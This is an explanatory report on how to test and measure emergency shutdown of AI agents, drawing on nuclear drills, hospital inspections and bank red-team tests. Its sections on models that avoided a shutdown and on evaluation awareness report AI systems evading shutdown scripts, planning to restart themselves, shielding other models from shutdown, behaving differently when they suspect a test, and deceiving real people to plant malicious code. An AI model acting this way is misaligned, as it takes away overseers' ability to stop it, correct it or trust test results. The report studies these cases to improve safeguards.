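The device would fail on about 23 percent of demands, and nearly all of that comes from faults the test can't find. (The formula exaggerates somewhat over long periods, and an exact calculation gives about 20 percent.)

| Test, with one hidden failure per ten years | Average chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Monthly, reveals all failures | 0.4% |
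| Yearly, reveals all failures | 5% |
| Yearly, reveals 90% | 9.5% |
| Monthly, reveals 60% | 20% |
| Yearly, reveals 60% | 23% |

A company that tests yearly with 60 percent coverage would gain only three percentage points by repeating the same test every month, but more than thirteen by raising coverage to 90 percent, even if it still tested yearly. On the Deepwater Horizon, crews passed weekly tests that never used the miswired valve, so running the same tests every day would not have revealed the fault.

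A test of the payments agent on a quiet system might miss an off command that fails under heavy load, a login that still works after the agent stops, or a copy of the agent running under another account. Varying the test conditions would make more of these faults detectable.

Nobody has published a hidden-failure rate for AI shutdown mechanisms, and the rate for software that engineers change every week could be far above 0.1 per year. If something breaks the switch once a year on average, even monthly tests with full coverage leave about a 4 percent chance that it won't work when needed. A company can roughly estimate its own rate by dividing the number of faults its tests have found by the number of years it has been testing. It can also test the switch after every significant change to the agent, since that is when a new fault is most likely.

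### How people behave when inspectors arrive

Staff who know they are in a drill may do better than they would on an ordinary night. Evidence for this comes from unannounced inspections of American hospitals by the Joint Commission, an accreditation body. A team led by Harvard researchers compared Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, with about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks and 1.46 million in the other weeks.

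Within 30 days of admission, 7.03 percent of patients admitted during inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 800 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93 percent in inspection weeks and 6.41 percent in other weeks.

Hospitals could not choose their inspection weeks, and the patients in the two groups were similar, so selection is an unlikely explanation. The effect is small, though, and its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22 points, only just excludes zero. The researchers found no significant differences in their other measures, such as certain infections. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that they thought greater vigilance under observation might explain the lower mortality.

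These inspections were unannounced, so staff couldn't spend weeks preparing, but they could still try harder once the inspectors walked in. A shutdown drill should therefore be unannounced too, and staff shouldn't learn that it is a drill until it is over. We can't tell from the hospital figures how much a visible observer would improve shutdown times. The effect might be larger than in hospitals, because it is easier for an engineer to stay alert for an hour than for hospital staff to do so throughout an inspection, which can last for days.

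### Scored drills at nuclear plants

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used drill results to compare power plants since 2000, which makes its system a useful model for scoring AI drills. During a drill, plant staff have to classify the emergency by severity, notify state and local authorities, and recommend measures such as evacuation. The NRC counts each of these tasks as an "opportunity", and staff succeed if they complete it correctly and on time, generally within 15 minutes.

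The plant's score is the share of opportunities its staff handled successfully over the previous eight quarters, including any in real emergencies. A score of at least 90 percent is rated green, a score below 90 percent white, and a score below 70 percent yellow. The NRC monitors plants rated white or yellow more closely. A second indicator discourages plants from always sending their best team by tracking the share of key emergency staff who took part in a drill or real event over the same two years. Its thresholds are 80 and 60 percent.

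An AI regulator could copy much of this, including the time limits, the two-year window and the count of who has practiced, but it would need to avoid some known weaknesses. The plants score most of their own drills, although NRC inspectors check the data and watch a large exercise about every two years. Nearly all plants stay green, so the indicator rarely distinguishes a good plant from a mediocre one.

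An overall percentage can also hide a serious gap. Suppose a plant has 100 opportunities in two years: 50 classifications, 42 notifications and 8 recommendations to protect the public. If staff get every recommendation wrong and everything else right, the plant scores 92 percent and keeps its green rating. An AI company's score could hide the same problem if it combined 90 easy successes at sending alerts with 10 failed attempts to find a second copy. Reporting each stage separately would prevent this.

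A 90 percent threshold is also unreliable when a company holds few drills. In 20 drills, a company whose stops succeed 85 percent of the time would have about a 40 percent chance of passing, which takes at least 18 successes.

The NRC's indicator mostly covers recognizing an emergency, making decisions and telling other people. Staff usually practice in a simulator or with simulated data while the reactor keeps running, so a good score is weak evidence that the physical shutdown equipment works. Plants test that equipment separately. An AI company can more easily test its staff and its shutdown mechanism together, because stopping and restarting an agent takes little effort.

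### A drill for the payments agent

In a full drill for the payments agent, two controllers from outside the on-call team would first open a supplier account that belongs to the company, so that any money the agent sends there comes back. They would tell one senior executive and the bank, but nobody who might have to respond. They would also write down what counts as success and a time limit, in this example 50 minutes, after which they would end the drill whatever the result.

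Before the drill starts, the controllers set up a second copy of the agent under another account and point it at the same test supplier. They then plant the signal by sending invoices in an unfamiliar layout, which the agent pays twice. The problem has to enter where a real one would, because if the controllers set off the alarm themselves, they skip detection, the stage that failed most often in the known AI incidents. The payments should also be of normal size, because a monitor might treat repeated $1 payments differently from repeated $2,000 ones.

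The duty staff respond with their usual tools. The engineer on call needs authority to halt the agent, including its real payments, without first asking whether this is an exercise. At a company with a time limit like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the controllers could use an ambiguous signal to test whether staff pause when the time runs out.

Some of the switches may belong to other companies. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) suggests working out where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them. In a drill, staff should actually call the cloud provider's emergency number, since the number in the plan may be out of date.

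Once the staff report a successful stop, the controllers count what is still running. They compare the agent's console with sources outside it, such as the bank's records, the cloud provider's list of active machines and the logins still in use. Microsoft, in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), recommends that controls outside the model keep independently verifiable records, which would make this count more reliable. An invented log shows why the count matters:

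| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent sends the first duplicate payment |
| 14 | An alert reaches the engineer on call |
| 29 | She decides to stop the agent |
| 30 | She sends the off command |
| 31 | The main agent sends its last payment |
| 36 | She reports that the agent has stopped |
| 50 | The second copy is still paying, and the controllers end the drill |

The drill failed because of the second copy, and the company learned that its engineers can't see agents running under other accounts. Without that copy, the company would have recorded a stop in 36 minutes.

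The drill should also cover *failover*, the switch to a backup when the main system stops. Payroll still has to go out, so the drill should show that staff can run it by hand or on another system. Failover can also undo the stop if the backup is another copy of the agent with the same fault. Backup power can also defeat a stop. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Cutting the grid supply would not have stopped an AI system in either case.

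In the last stage, restoration, somebody with the authority to approve a restart checks that the cause is gone, then lets the agent run with a low spending limit while staff watch it. A drill that ends at shutdown would miss failures like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. Afterwards, the controllers tell everyone that it was a drill, record how long each stage took, and give every fault an owner and a date for a repeat test.

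This drill uses an agent that doesn't resist being stopped, so it mainly tests the people and the mechanisms.

### Stopping a service that people depend on

A full drill often causes little downtime, though managers may object to any deliberate outage. Four drills a year with 30 minutes of downtime each add up to two hours, or about 0.02 percent of the year, while a contract that promises 99.9 percent availability allows nearly nine hours. Netflix has for years run a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off servers in its live service at random, so that engineers have to build software that survives the loss. The program shows that a large company can accept deliberate disruption, although its purpose is to keep a service running rather than to stop it.

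The objection is stronger when the drill disrupts people other than those running it. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work in organizations around the world and that they need a plan for one. If a hospital uses an AI service to sort urgent scans, a surprise halt could delay a diagnosis. The supplier could warn the hospital without telling its own engineers, and the hospital could put extra staff on the manual process that day. The drill would still test whether the supplier can stop the system, but it would show less about how the hospital copes without warning.

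A company can limit the disruption of a live drill by stopping the system in stages. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator could halt one session every week and the whole account once a year. It could also disable a single ability, as Google did during a real incident in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

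With staged stops, a company gets less evidence about the largest stop, the one it would need in its worst emergency. Halting a session may use different software and permissions from halting an account, so a hundred successful session stops don't show that the account switch works. The company would have only one result a year for the account switch, so reaching the 26 percent bound would take ten years.

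Engineers can also run the drill on a copy of the system with fake data and no customers, which lets them repeat dangerous scenarios, such as an agent deleting files, dozens of times. But a copy usually has less traffic, fewer connections to other systems and none of the forgotten accounts that built up around the original. Engineers also have little reason to hesitate when they know no customer will lose service. Drills on a copy can therefore test how well engineers carry out a stop, but they give little evidence of whether anyone would dare to stop the real system.

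If a sudden halt could injure someone, a surprise drill may be acceptable only on a copy of the system. The company can still stop the live system at a planned time, such as between patients or overnight, to check that the stop mechanism works there too.

### Keeping drills from becoming routine

People who repeat the same drill learn to anticipate its steps. The NRC had this problem with familiar exercises in which the accident grew steadily worse and ended in a release of radiation. Since 2011 its rules have required more varied scenarios, including attacks on the plant, emergencies that escalate quickly and accidents with little or no release.

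The payments agent's owner could vary the fault, the time of day, the staff on duty and which shutdown mechanisms work. In one drill, the off switch might be unavailable, so the engineer has to block the agent's access to the bank instead. In another, the alert might be false and the right decision might be to leave the agent running, because a company that only rehearses real faults teaches its staff to stop the agent at every alert.

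Varying the scenarios makes it harder to gather evidence about any one of them. Sixty successful drills spread evenly over 12 scenarios support an upper bound of about 5 percent on the failure rate for the whole mixture, but each scenario has only five results, which support a bound of 45 percent. Variety also makes it hard for a company to tell whether it is improving, since this quarter's scenario may have been harder than the last. Repeating one standard scenario every year, among the varied ones, would allow some comparison.

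Frequent surprise drills may also lead staff to mistake a real alert for a drill and respond slowly. The best protection is a rule that staff must treat every alert as real until someone tells them otherwise after the stop. That rule works only if drills are rare enough for people to tolerate. One surprise drill a week would produce 59 results in 14 months, but would wake engineers at night for faults that don't exist. A monthly full drill with nightly automated tests of the switch is probably more sustainable, but would take almost five years to produce 59 full-drill results.

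### Drills that AI companies and governments have held

No AI developer or government appears to have published the results of a full, timed shutdown drill from 2025 or 2026. The clearest public claim by a developer is still Z.ai's unverified survey answer. The real stops at OpenAI and Hugging Face are better documented than any rehearsal.

Most known preparations are closer to discussion exercises than to live drills. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October on worst-case planning by top industry executives. Such planning could help a company act quickly after a disaster, but it does not show that anyone has practiced stopping a model.

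Drills would fit into China's 2025 guidelines on emergencies involving generative AI, which divide the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) recommends regular tabletop exercises that simulate past incidents and near misses. These would help staff remember what went wrong last time, but they can't measure how long it takes to stop a system.

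In its December 2026 framework, Microsoft goes further and calls for an externally controlled "safety brake" on high-consequence systems, a tested backstop that could pause, isolate or terminate unauthorized activity. It also calls on governments to plan exercises for severe incidents, including cross-border ones. In its summary, Microsoft does not specify how often to test the brake or how fast it should work.

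California may be the first government to require something like a drill. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed officials to advise on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organization verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes their recommendations, which include verified shutdown protocols and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

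Ongoing verification that a switch works demands more than either bill in Congress, because it would apply before an emergency. Its value would depend on whether the verifier times a stop on a running system or only reads the company's protocol. The executive order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving verifiers, so state-approved verifiers are unlikely to test any switches before then.

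## What would red-team tests show?

In a live drill, the controllers plant a fault and leave the staff to deal with it. A *red-team test* adds an adversary, played by people or models who are authorized to test whether safeguards hold. For an emergency stop, the adversary could be a criminal who has taken over the agent, a dishonest employee, or the agent itself.

An attacker makes backups less reliable than they look. If the payments agent has two off switches and each fails 5 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will fail together one time in 400. But if one administrator account controls both switches, an attacker who gets into that account can disable them together, and the company can't learn how likely that is from any number of successful drills. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of some research machines in the July 2026 incident.

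### Staged attacks on live banks

Financial regulators have the most developed system for testing whole organizations against an opponent. They call it threat-led penetration testing, because the testers imitate attackers that each firm has reason to fear. The Bank of England runs a program called CBEST, and the EU's central banks have an equivalent framework called TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the most important financial firms to undergo this kind of testing, normally at least once every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

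While a test is running, only a small control team inside the firm, the firm's board, the testers, the outside firm that researches likely attackers, and the supervising authority know about it. They use a code name where possible. The Commission's reason for this secrecy is that security staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. Hospital staff may react to inspectors in a similar way.

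A threat-intelligence provider from outside the firm studies it, typically for about four weeks, and proposes attacks on each critical function in the test. The head of the control team picks at least three, only one of which may be based on a speculative future threat, and the authority must approve the intelligence report. Some firms may use their own staff as testers, but they must use outside testers at least every third time. The firm still chooses and pays its outside providers, as the Gujarat factories once did with their auditors, though the authority can block a choice that doesn't meet the rules.

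The testers then attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login they failed to obtain, so they can test the later defenses too.

Afterward, the testers and the defenders each write a report and replay the attack together, all within ten weeks. The firm later submits a plan that lists each weakness with its root cause, a proposed fix, an expected completion date and the person responsible. Equifax had good tests but no such discipline about repairs. The authority then issues an attestation, which confirms that the firm carried out the test according to the rules. It doesn't confirm that the defenders stopped the attack, so customers would be wrong to treat it as a certificate of security.

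These tests can give good evidence about detection but weak evidence about execution and confirmation, because the defenders may never finish removing the testers. When defenders notice the testers, the control team looks for a way to continue the test in secret, and it contains the bank's response if that escalates too far. This protects the bank from a needless crisis and makes good use of the 12 weeks.

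A test of the payments agent should continue until the staff have finished their response. As a head start, the company could give the testers the same access as a hijacked agent. Their only goal would be to get a payment through to an account the company owns after the staff have reported that the agent is stopped. The company would learn whether any money moved after that report and how long the staff took to notice.

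### What testers found at regulated firms

British regulators publish a yearly summary of their tests without naming the firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests at banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure firms. Testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. The Bank does not say how many attempts failed, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from these figures.

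Several of the weaknesses resemble those at Target and Equifax. Some firms had poorly tuned alerts, did not inspect network traffic properly, or failed to notice data leaving. Others had unpatched systems, let staff keep passwords in spreadsheets, or had help desks that barely checked who was calling.

The same firms had rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and on average they scored above target in all four areas. They rated themselves highest on day-to-day operations, which the Bank takes as a sign of "effective mechanisms for operational response". A reader who had only the self-assessments would have expected better test results, but the two don't flatly contradict each other, because a firm can know a great deal about attackers in general and still miss one in its own network.

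All these firms answer to financial regulators with detailed security rules. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that basic gaps persist even in some of the world's most regulated institutions. The previous year's tests also found continued gaps in basic defenses, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024*. So strict rules, and presumably many passed audits, did not keep the testers out.

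The summaries can't show whether firms with better compliance records did better in the tests. The Bank doesn't record which firms held certificates or how many of the 13 had each weakness, and it doesn't publish how long defenders took to detect or remove the testers. The Bank of England (2023) explained in an earlier edition that the findings draw on assessments of detection and response as well as on penetration tests, so the regulators must know a good deal about how long defenders took. They could probably compare firms' audit results with their test results without naming any firm.

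### Models that avoided a shutdown

Testers of banks assume that the software itself takes no side. With an AI agent, that assumption needs its own test.

The best-known red-team test comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might escape human control. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 leading models. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Each model had to solve a list of math problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model was told that using the command again would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it answered later problems, which it could do only by avoiding the shutdown.

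Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made a large difference, though not for every model:

| Instruction to the model | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing a shutdown | 88–95% across the three models | | |
| Comply with a shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | | | 67% |
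| Compliance has priority over every other instruction | | | 2% |

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

A team at Google DeepMind later ran a similar test and argued that the models had resisted shutdown because the instructions were unclear. The user had asked for all the problems to be solved, and a shutdown would prevent that. Headlines about the earlier experiment had suggested instead that the models wanted to survive. When the team told three models that the shutdown took priority and explained exactly how to comply, resistance fell to zero. It stayed there when the team added that a newer model would replace them, which is when a survival drive ought to show most clearly. The models also complied whenever the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

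Palisade's researchers largely agree. They attribute the behavior to the unfinished task and never claimed to have found a general drive to survive. The remaining disagreement is about how reassuring this is. If a model resists only because its instructions conflict, the owner of the payments agent can add a sentence about priorities and repeat the test. But staying switched on helps with almost any task, so the same conflict can arise in situations the instructions don't cover. And if training gives a model goals of its own, clearer instructions may not override them. The experiment can't settle that, because all the goals in it came from the prompt.

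Thorstad also urges caution because the task involved no serious harm, it was one task in one study, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model out of 13. He is arguing about whether AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and these results are thin evidence for that. But a company about to give Grok 4 access to its bank account in 2025 would have had good reason to take them seriously.

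An agent's motive for not stopping matters less during an emergency. If it keeps paying invoices, it costs $6,000 a minute whether it does so to finish the batch or to avoid being shut down.

### Sixty-three thousand requests to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 2026 models and more realistic work. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, then recorded what a model did next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six versions of the request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could ask for a check of the request's digital signature to find out whether it came from the model's operator.

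With that check available, models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming problems, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. The table shows results for the command-line tasks. Its last column comes from a separate test of whether agents correctly kept working after reading a fake stop request that the researchers had hidden in a file or query result.

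| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped on a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

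Fable 5's rate of resisting stop requests fell from 23 percent to zero when it could check who was asking, so its apparent resistance may have been largely a reasonable response to unverified requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request, but it also stopped for most fake ones, which would let anyone who can send the company an invoice halt its payments. A red team should therefore test for unauthorized stops as well as failures to stop.

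In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of them. Some models responded that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that ended with an order to stop as a reason to work faster.

On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most models that failed to stop issued the next command without stating a refusal. A monitor that looks for stated refusals would miss most of these cases.

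Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model cooperates with a request, so these percentages are not failure rates for an off switch. They blocked the model's commands during the tests on benchmark tasks, did not check that a process had ended for good, and gave the models no chance to prevent a request from being sent. A well-designed off switch ends the agent's process from outside and doesn't need the agent's consent. Palisade's models could get around the shutdown because they had access to the script. The operator of the payments agent should keep the switch where the agent can't access it, then have a red team verify that.

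An incident outside any test, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, suggests what a red team should look for. An internal model read in a chat that an update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself but dropped the idea. It then warned the researcher it worked for, asked for a missing access key and moved itself to the new setup. This was arguably helpful, and an OpenAI safety researcher said it did not count as misalignment, but he added that a model that prepares for shutdowns could make other failures worse.

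In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to keep other models from being shut down, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. If stopping the payments agent depends on an AI monitor raising the alarm, the red team should test the two together.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model may stop when told to in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models, often before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let people monitor AI systems. In AISI's December 2026 findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

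Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, which counts only cases where signs of test awareness inside the model are linked to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that by this measure the share was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

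Without that missing number, a reader can't tell how low a failure rate a clean result supports. If a model stops in all 1,000 tests, the formula used for drills gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on its failure rate. But if the model recognized 960 of them as tests and would have stopped in those however it behaves in real use, only the other 40 count as evidence, and the bound rises to about 7 percent. If recognition makes no difference to its behavior, all 1,000 count and the bound stays at 0.3 percent.

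Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software by deceiving real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

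XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in this situation, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they were better at recognizing the test. The developer and the government's testers disagree even after studying the same incident closely, so an outside customer has little chance of settling the question from a published score.

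Testers can make their tests harder to recognize. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The benchmark tasks scored above 0.9 out of 1 before any request to stop. The real developer sessions scored only 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 that the judges gave to transcripts of genuine use. Requests late in a session seemed less suspicious than early ones. A company could go further and occasionally send its own agent a genuine stop request during ordinary work, so the agent would have nothing fake to recognize.

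### What a pass and a failure each establish

If one payment reaches the testers' account after the all-clear, the company knows that its stop can fail, however many drills went well. It still has to find out whether the software, the staff or an unclear instruction was at fault, and one failure doesn't show how often the same thing would happen in real use. Testers may also miss some failures. AISI, for example, treats its count of models' attempts to cheat in tests as a lower bound because the monitor can miss some.

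A pass shows only that these testers did not succeed with the time and access they had. Suppose a supplier's stop mechanism has a weakness that would take a skilled team 40 weeks to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each week. A 12-week test has a 26 percent chance of exposing it, while an equally skilled attacker with a year has a 73 percent chance. If half of all suppliers have such a weakness, a pass lowers the chance that a given supplier has it from 50 percent to about 43 percent, and a failure raises it to 100 percent.

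A passed test also shows less when testers have limited access. Outside testers have often received only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has a commercial interest in this argument because it is moving into that business, but OpenAI's timeline supports its claim about when the incident began.

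A passed red-team test also goes out of date when the attackers improve. METR judged in early 2026 that agents could not withstand a determined shutdown effort, but that judgment covered only the agents of that time. As with drills, once the payments agent's owner replaces the underlying model, an earlier pass is weak evidence that the agent can still be stopped.

A supplier that reports passing a red-team test should say who attacked the system, for how long, with what access and against which version, and whether the defenders had to carry out the stop in full. If the supplier has never failed such a test, a customer should also ask how hard the testers were allowed to try.

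## Which outcome measures would show it, and what study would test the link?

Drills and red-team tests produce logs, but one company's logs are hard to compare with another's. A customer choosing between two suppliers needs a few numbers that both calculate the same way, and so does a researcher studying whether certificates predict anything.

### A small set of measures

Most of the measures need only six times, which a company can note for every stop, real or rehearsed:

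- t0, the first unwanted action;
- t1, when an alert reaches someone who can respond, or triggers an automatic rule;
- t2, the decision to stop;
- t3, the last unwanted action;
- t4, when staff confirm that nothing is still running;
- t5, when normal service resumes.

| Measure | Formula | Where the number comes from | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | t1 − t0 | Alert log, and an outside record of the first unwanted action | Start the clock at the alert |
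| Time to decide | t2 − t1 | Time-stamped messages between staff | Stop the agent at every alert |
| Time to execute | t3 − t2 | Records the agent can't change, such as the bank's | Hold drills on an idle agent |
| Time to confirm | t4 − t3 | The message giving the all-clear | Give the all-clear without looking |
| Instances reached | Copies stopped ÷ copies running | The cloud provider's list of active machines | Leave unlisted copies out of the count |
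| Credentials reached | Logins and keys disabled ÷ logins and keys the agent could use | The login system and a search of stored files | Count only the keys the company issued |
| Activity remaining | Unwanted actions per hour after the all-clear ÷ the rate before the stop | Outside records covering several days | Stop counting after ten minutes |
| False stops | Stops without a real fault ÷ hours of operation | The stop log, reviewed by another team | Record them as maintenance |
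| Time to restore | t5 − t4 | Service log | Restart before fixing the cause |

The first four measures add up to the time to stop, but that total means little without the next three. In the invented drill for the payments agent, the engineer reported a stop after 36 minutes, but she had reached only one of two copies. If both copies paid at the same rate, half the activity remained. A company that published only the 36 minutes would be presenting a failed stop as a fairly quick one. It should record any stop that leaves something running as unfinished and give no time for it.

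The start time is the easiest part of the measurement to manipulate, often without any dishonesty. In a talk published by IT Revolution, a speaker described the duration of an incident as "fuzzy on both ends", because somebody has to decide when it began and when it was over. OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident took either five and a half hours or 54 days, depending on which event counts as the start. Automating the response doesn't remove the problem. *AIR* (2026) presents a system that responds to incidents in AI agents, and reports how long the system took to recognize an incident, to contain it and repair the damage, and to write a new rule against similar incidents. Timing starts when an action triggers one of the system's existing rules. That is reasonable for measuring how much the system slows an agent down, but an incident that triggers no rule is never timed. Drills are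 better here because the controllers plant the fault and know exactly when it takes effect.

Several of the measures also need to be reported in pairs. Rootly, which sells incident management software, warns that engineers with a target for acknowledging alerts will acknowledge them quickly, whether or not they then deal with them. A team can also cut its decision time to almost nothing by stopping the agent at every alert, but a customer who sees both measures will notice that false stops have risen.

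### Why averages mislead

Suppose a company has stopped its agent ten times, taking 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 240 minutes. The mean is 30.2 minutes, which isn't close to any of the actual times. The median of 6.5 minutes describes a typical stop well, but it would be the same if the longest stop had lasted a week.

For the payments agent, which sends out $6,000 a minute, these ten stops would cost about $1.8 million if payments continued until each stop was complete. The slowest stop accounts for $1.44 million, or 79 percent, so a buyer should ask about the worst case first. With only ten stops, the company could publish every stop time. With hundreds, it could give the median, the longest time, and the share that exceeded a limit set in advance.

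People outside the company experience something worse than its mean. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains why in terms of outages. Someone who runs into an outage at a random moment will probably have hit a long one, because long outages contain more moments. If *X* is the length of an outage, that person's average remaining wait is:

average remaining wait = mean of *X*² ÷ (2 × mean of *X*)

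For the ten stops, that is 5,807.6 ÷ 60.4, or about 96 minutes. A supplier who reports a wrong payment at a random moment during one of these episodes would wait another 96 minutes on average for the episode to end, about three times the mean in the company's report.

The mean is also unstable. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) suggests asking whether most of the total harm comes from a few long incidents. If so, durations may follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the total. The mean of a sample can then be far from the true mean. This company's next ten stops might average 7 minutes or 70 without any change in its abilities. The company could also deliberately halve the mean, to 15.6 minutes, by adding ten easy stops of one minute each.

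Even an accurate duration doesn't measure how much damage was done. Courtney Nash, who created a public database of software incidents called the VOID, found no relationship between how long an incident lasted and how bad it was, according to Silicon UK's *Verica Announces the Second Annual Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) Report*. Duration probably matters more for the payments agent, which loses money at a steady rate, than for an agent that deletes a customer database, which may do all its damage in the first second. Companies should record the loss, in dollars or files, as well as the duration.

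### Can a company tell whether it is getting faster?

The best-known test of average repair times is Google's *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Davidovič, 2021), which used simulation to find out whether a real improvement would show up in them. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.) The incident data came from three companies, which had 173, 103 and 609 incidents in 2019, according to slides by Nash. In each trial, Davidovič took two random samples of incidents, shortened every incident in one of them by 10 percent, and checked whether its mean was lower than the other's.

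Benninghoff (2024) quotes Davidovič's results in *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates*. Although the improvement was real in every trial, the mean got worse in 38 percent of trials for the first company, 40 percent for the second and 20 percent for the third. Davidovič concluded that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

Some engineers took this as a reason to stop measuring durations. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, thinks that goes too far. He ran a new simulation to find out how many incidents would be enough to detect a difference. He replaced the ordinary mean with the geometric mean, which a single extreme value affects much less, and counted a trial as a success only if the difference was statistically significant.

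| True reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Trials that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 38% |
| 50% | 100 | 97% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect two groups of 4,000, but 80 such companies could do it in one year. This estimate is a bit optimistic because it treats incidents at the same company as unrelated. Stops at one company share staff and software, so 100 of those stops provide less evidence than one stop at each of 100 companies.

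An AI operator will have far fewer than 100 stops to analyze. If its stop times vary as much as those in Benninghoff's simulation, and it compares ten drills before a change with ten after, its typical stop time has to fall by about 80 percent for it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Drills at a single company are therefore better for finding faults than for showing gradual progress. Learning what makes companies faster at stopping a system requires studying many of them.

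### Quiet years, near misses and partial stops

A supplier may offer a history without incidents instead of measurements. If a company has had no incidents in *T* years, the 95 percent upper bound on its yearly rate is about 3/*T*, so three years without an incident are still compatible with an average of one a year. The bound also assumes that the company would have noticed an incident.

Changes in rare events are even harder to detect. In an earlier simulation, Benninghoff modeled a very large firm that had about one security breach every three years until a new control cut the rate by a quarter. The firm had fewer breaches in the five years after the change than in the five years before it in 48 percent of trials, and more in 29 percent. Seeing fewer breaches in 96 percent of trials required comparing 250 years before the change with 250 years after it.

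Smaller events happen more often and can supply some of the missing data. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because of luck or a last safeguard. Suppose the payments agent sends forty duplicate payments to a supplier whose account has closed, and the bank returns them all. The company loses nothing, but it can still work out how long its staff took to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent.

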